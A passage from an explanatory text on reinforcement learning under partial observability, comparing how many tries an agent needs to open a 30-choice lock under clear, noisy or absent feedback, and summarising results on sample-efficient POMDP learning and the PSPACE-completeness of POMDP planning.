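Most environments fall between a clear display and a blank one. Suppose a lamp may come on after each choice, and is more likely to if the agent is still on the right path. The agent can settle one position at a time by trying both choices many times and keeping the one after which the lamp comes on more often. The figures in the table are for an agent that repeats each choice until the true difference in how often the lamp comes on is four standard errors, which makes a mistake at any position unlikely.

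| What the agent sees after each choice | Tries needed |
|---|---|
| Its exact position | At most 31 |
| A lamp that comes on 60% of the time on the right path and 40% off it | About 11,500 |
| A lamp that comes on 51% of the time on the right path and 49% off it | About 1.2 million |
| Nothing | About 537 million on average |

Noise makes the lock harder to open, but even a very noisy lamp is far better than none, because the agent can check each choice separately. Doubling the lock's length to 60 choices would roughly double the number of tries needed with a lamp, but multiply it by about a billion without one.

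Jin, Kakade and colleagues (2020) proved in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Undercomplete POMDPs* that a learner can find a nearly optimal policy in a polynomial number of tries if there are at least as many possible observations as hidden states and the observations distinguish the states well enough. Their algorithm learns a model that predicts observations and explores wherever higher rewards are still possible under that model. The less clearly the observations distinguish the states, the more tries it needs.

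Even a complete and correct model may not be enough to choose well. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that planning over a fixed number of steps in a POMDP is PSPACE-complete. Computer scientists believe that no method can solve every problem in that class quickly. Deb and Krishnan's oracle avoided this difficulty by comparing a short list of actions, so it was only approximately optimal even though it had the true probabilities.
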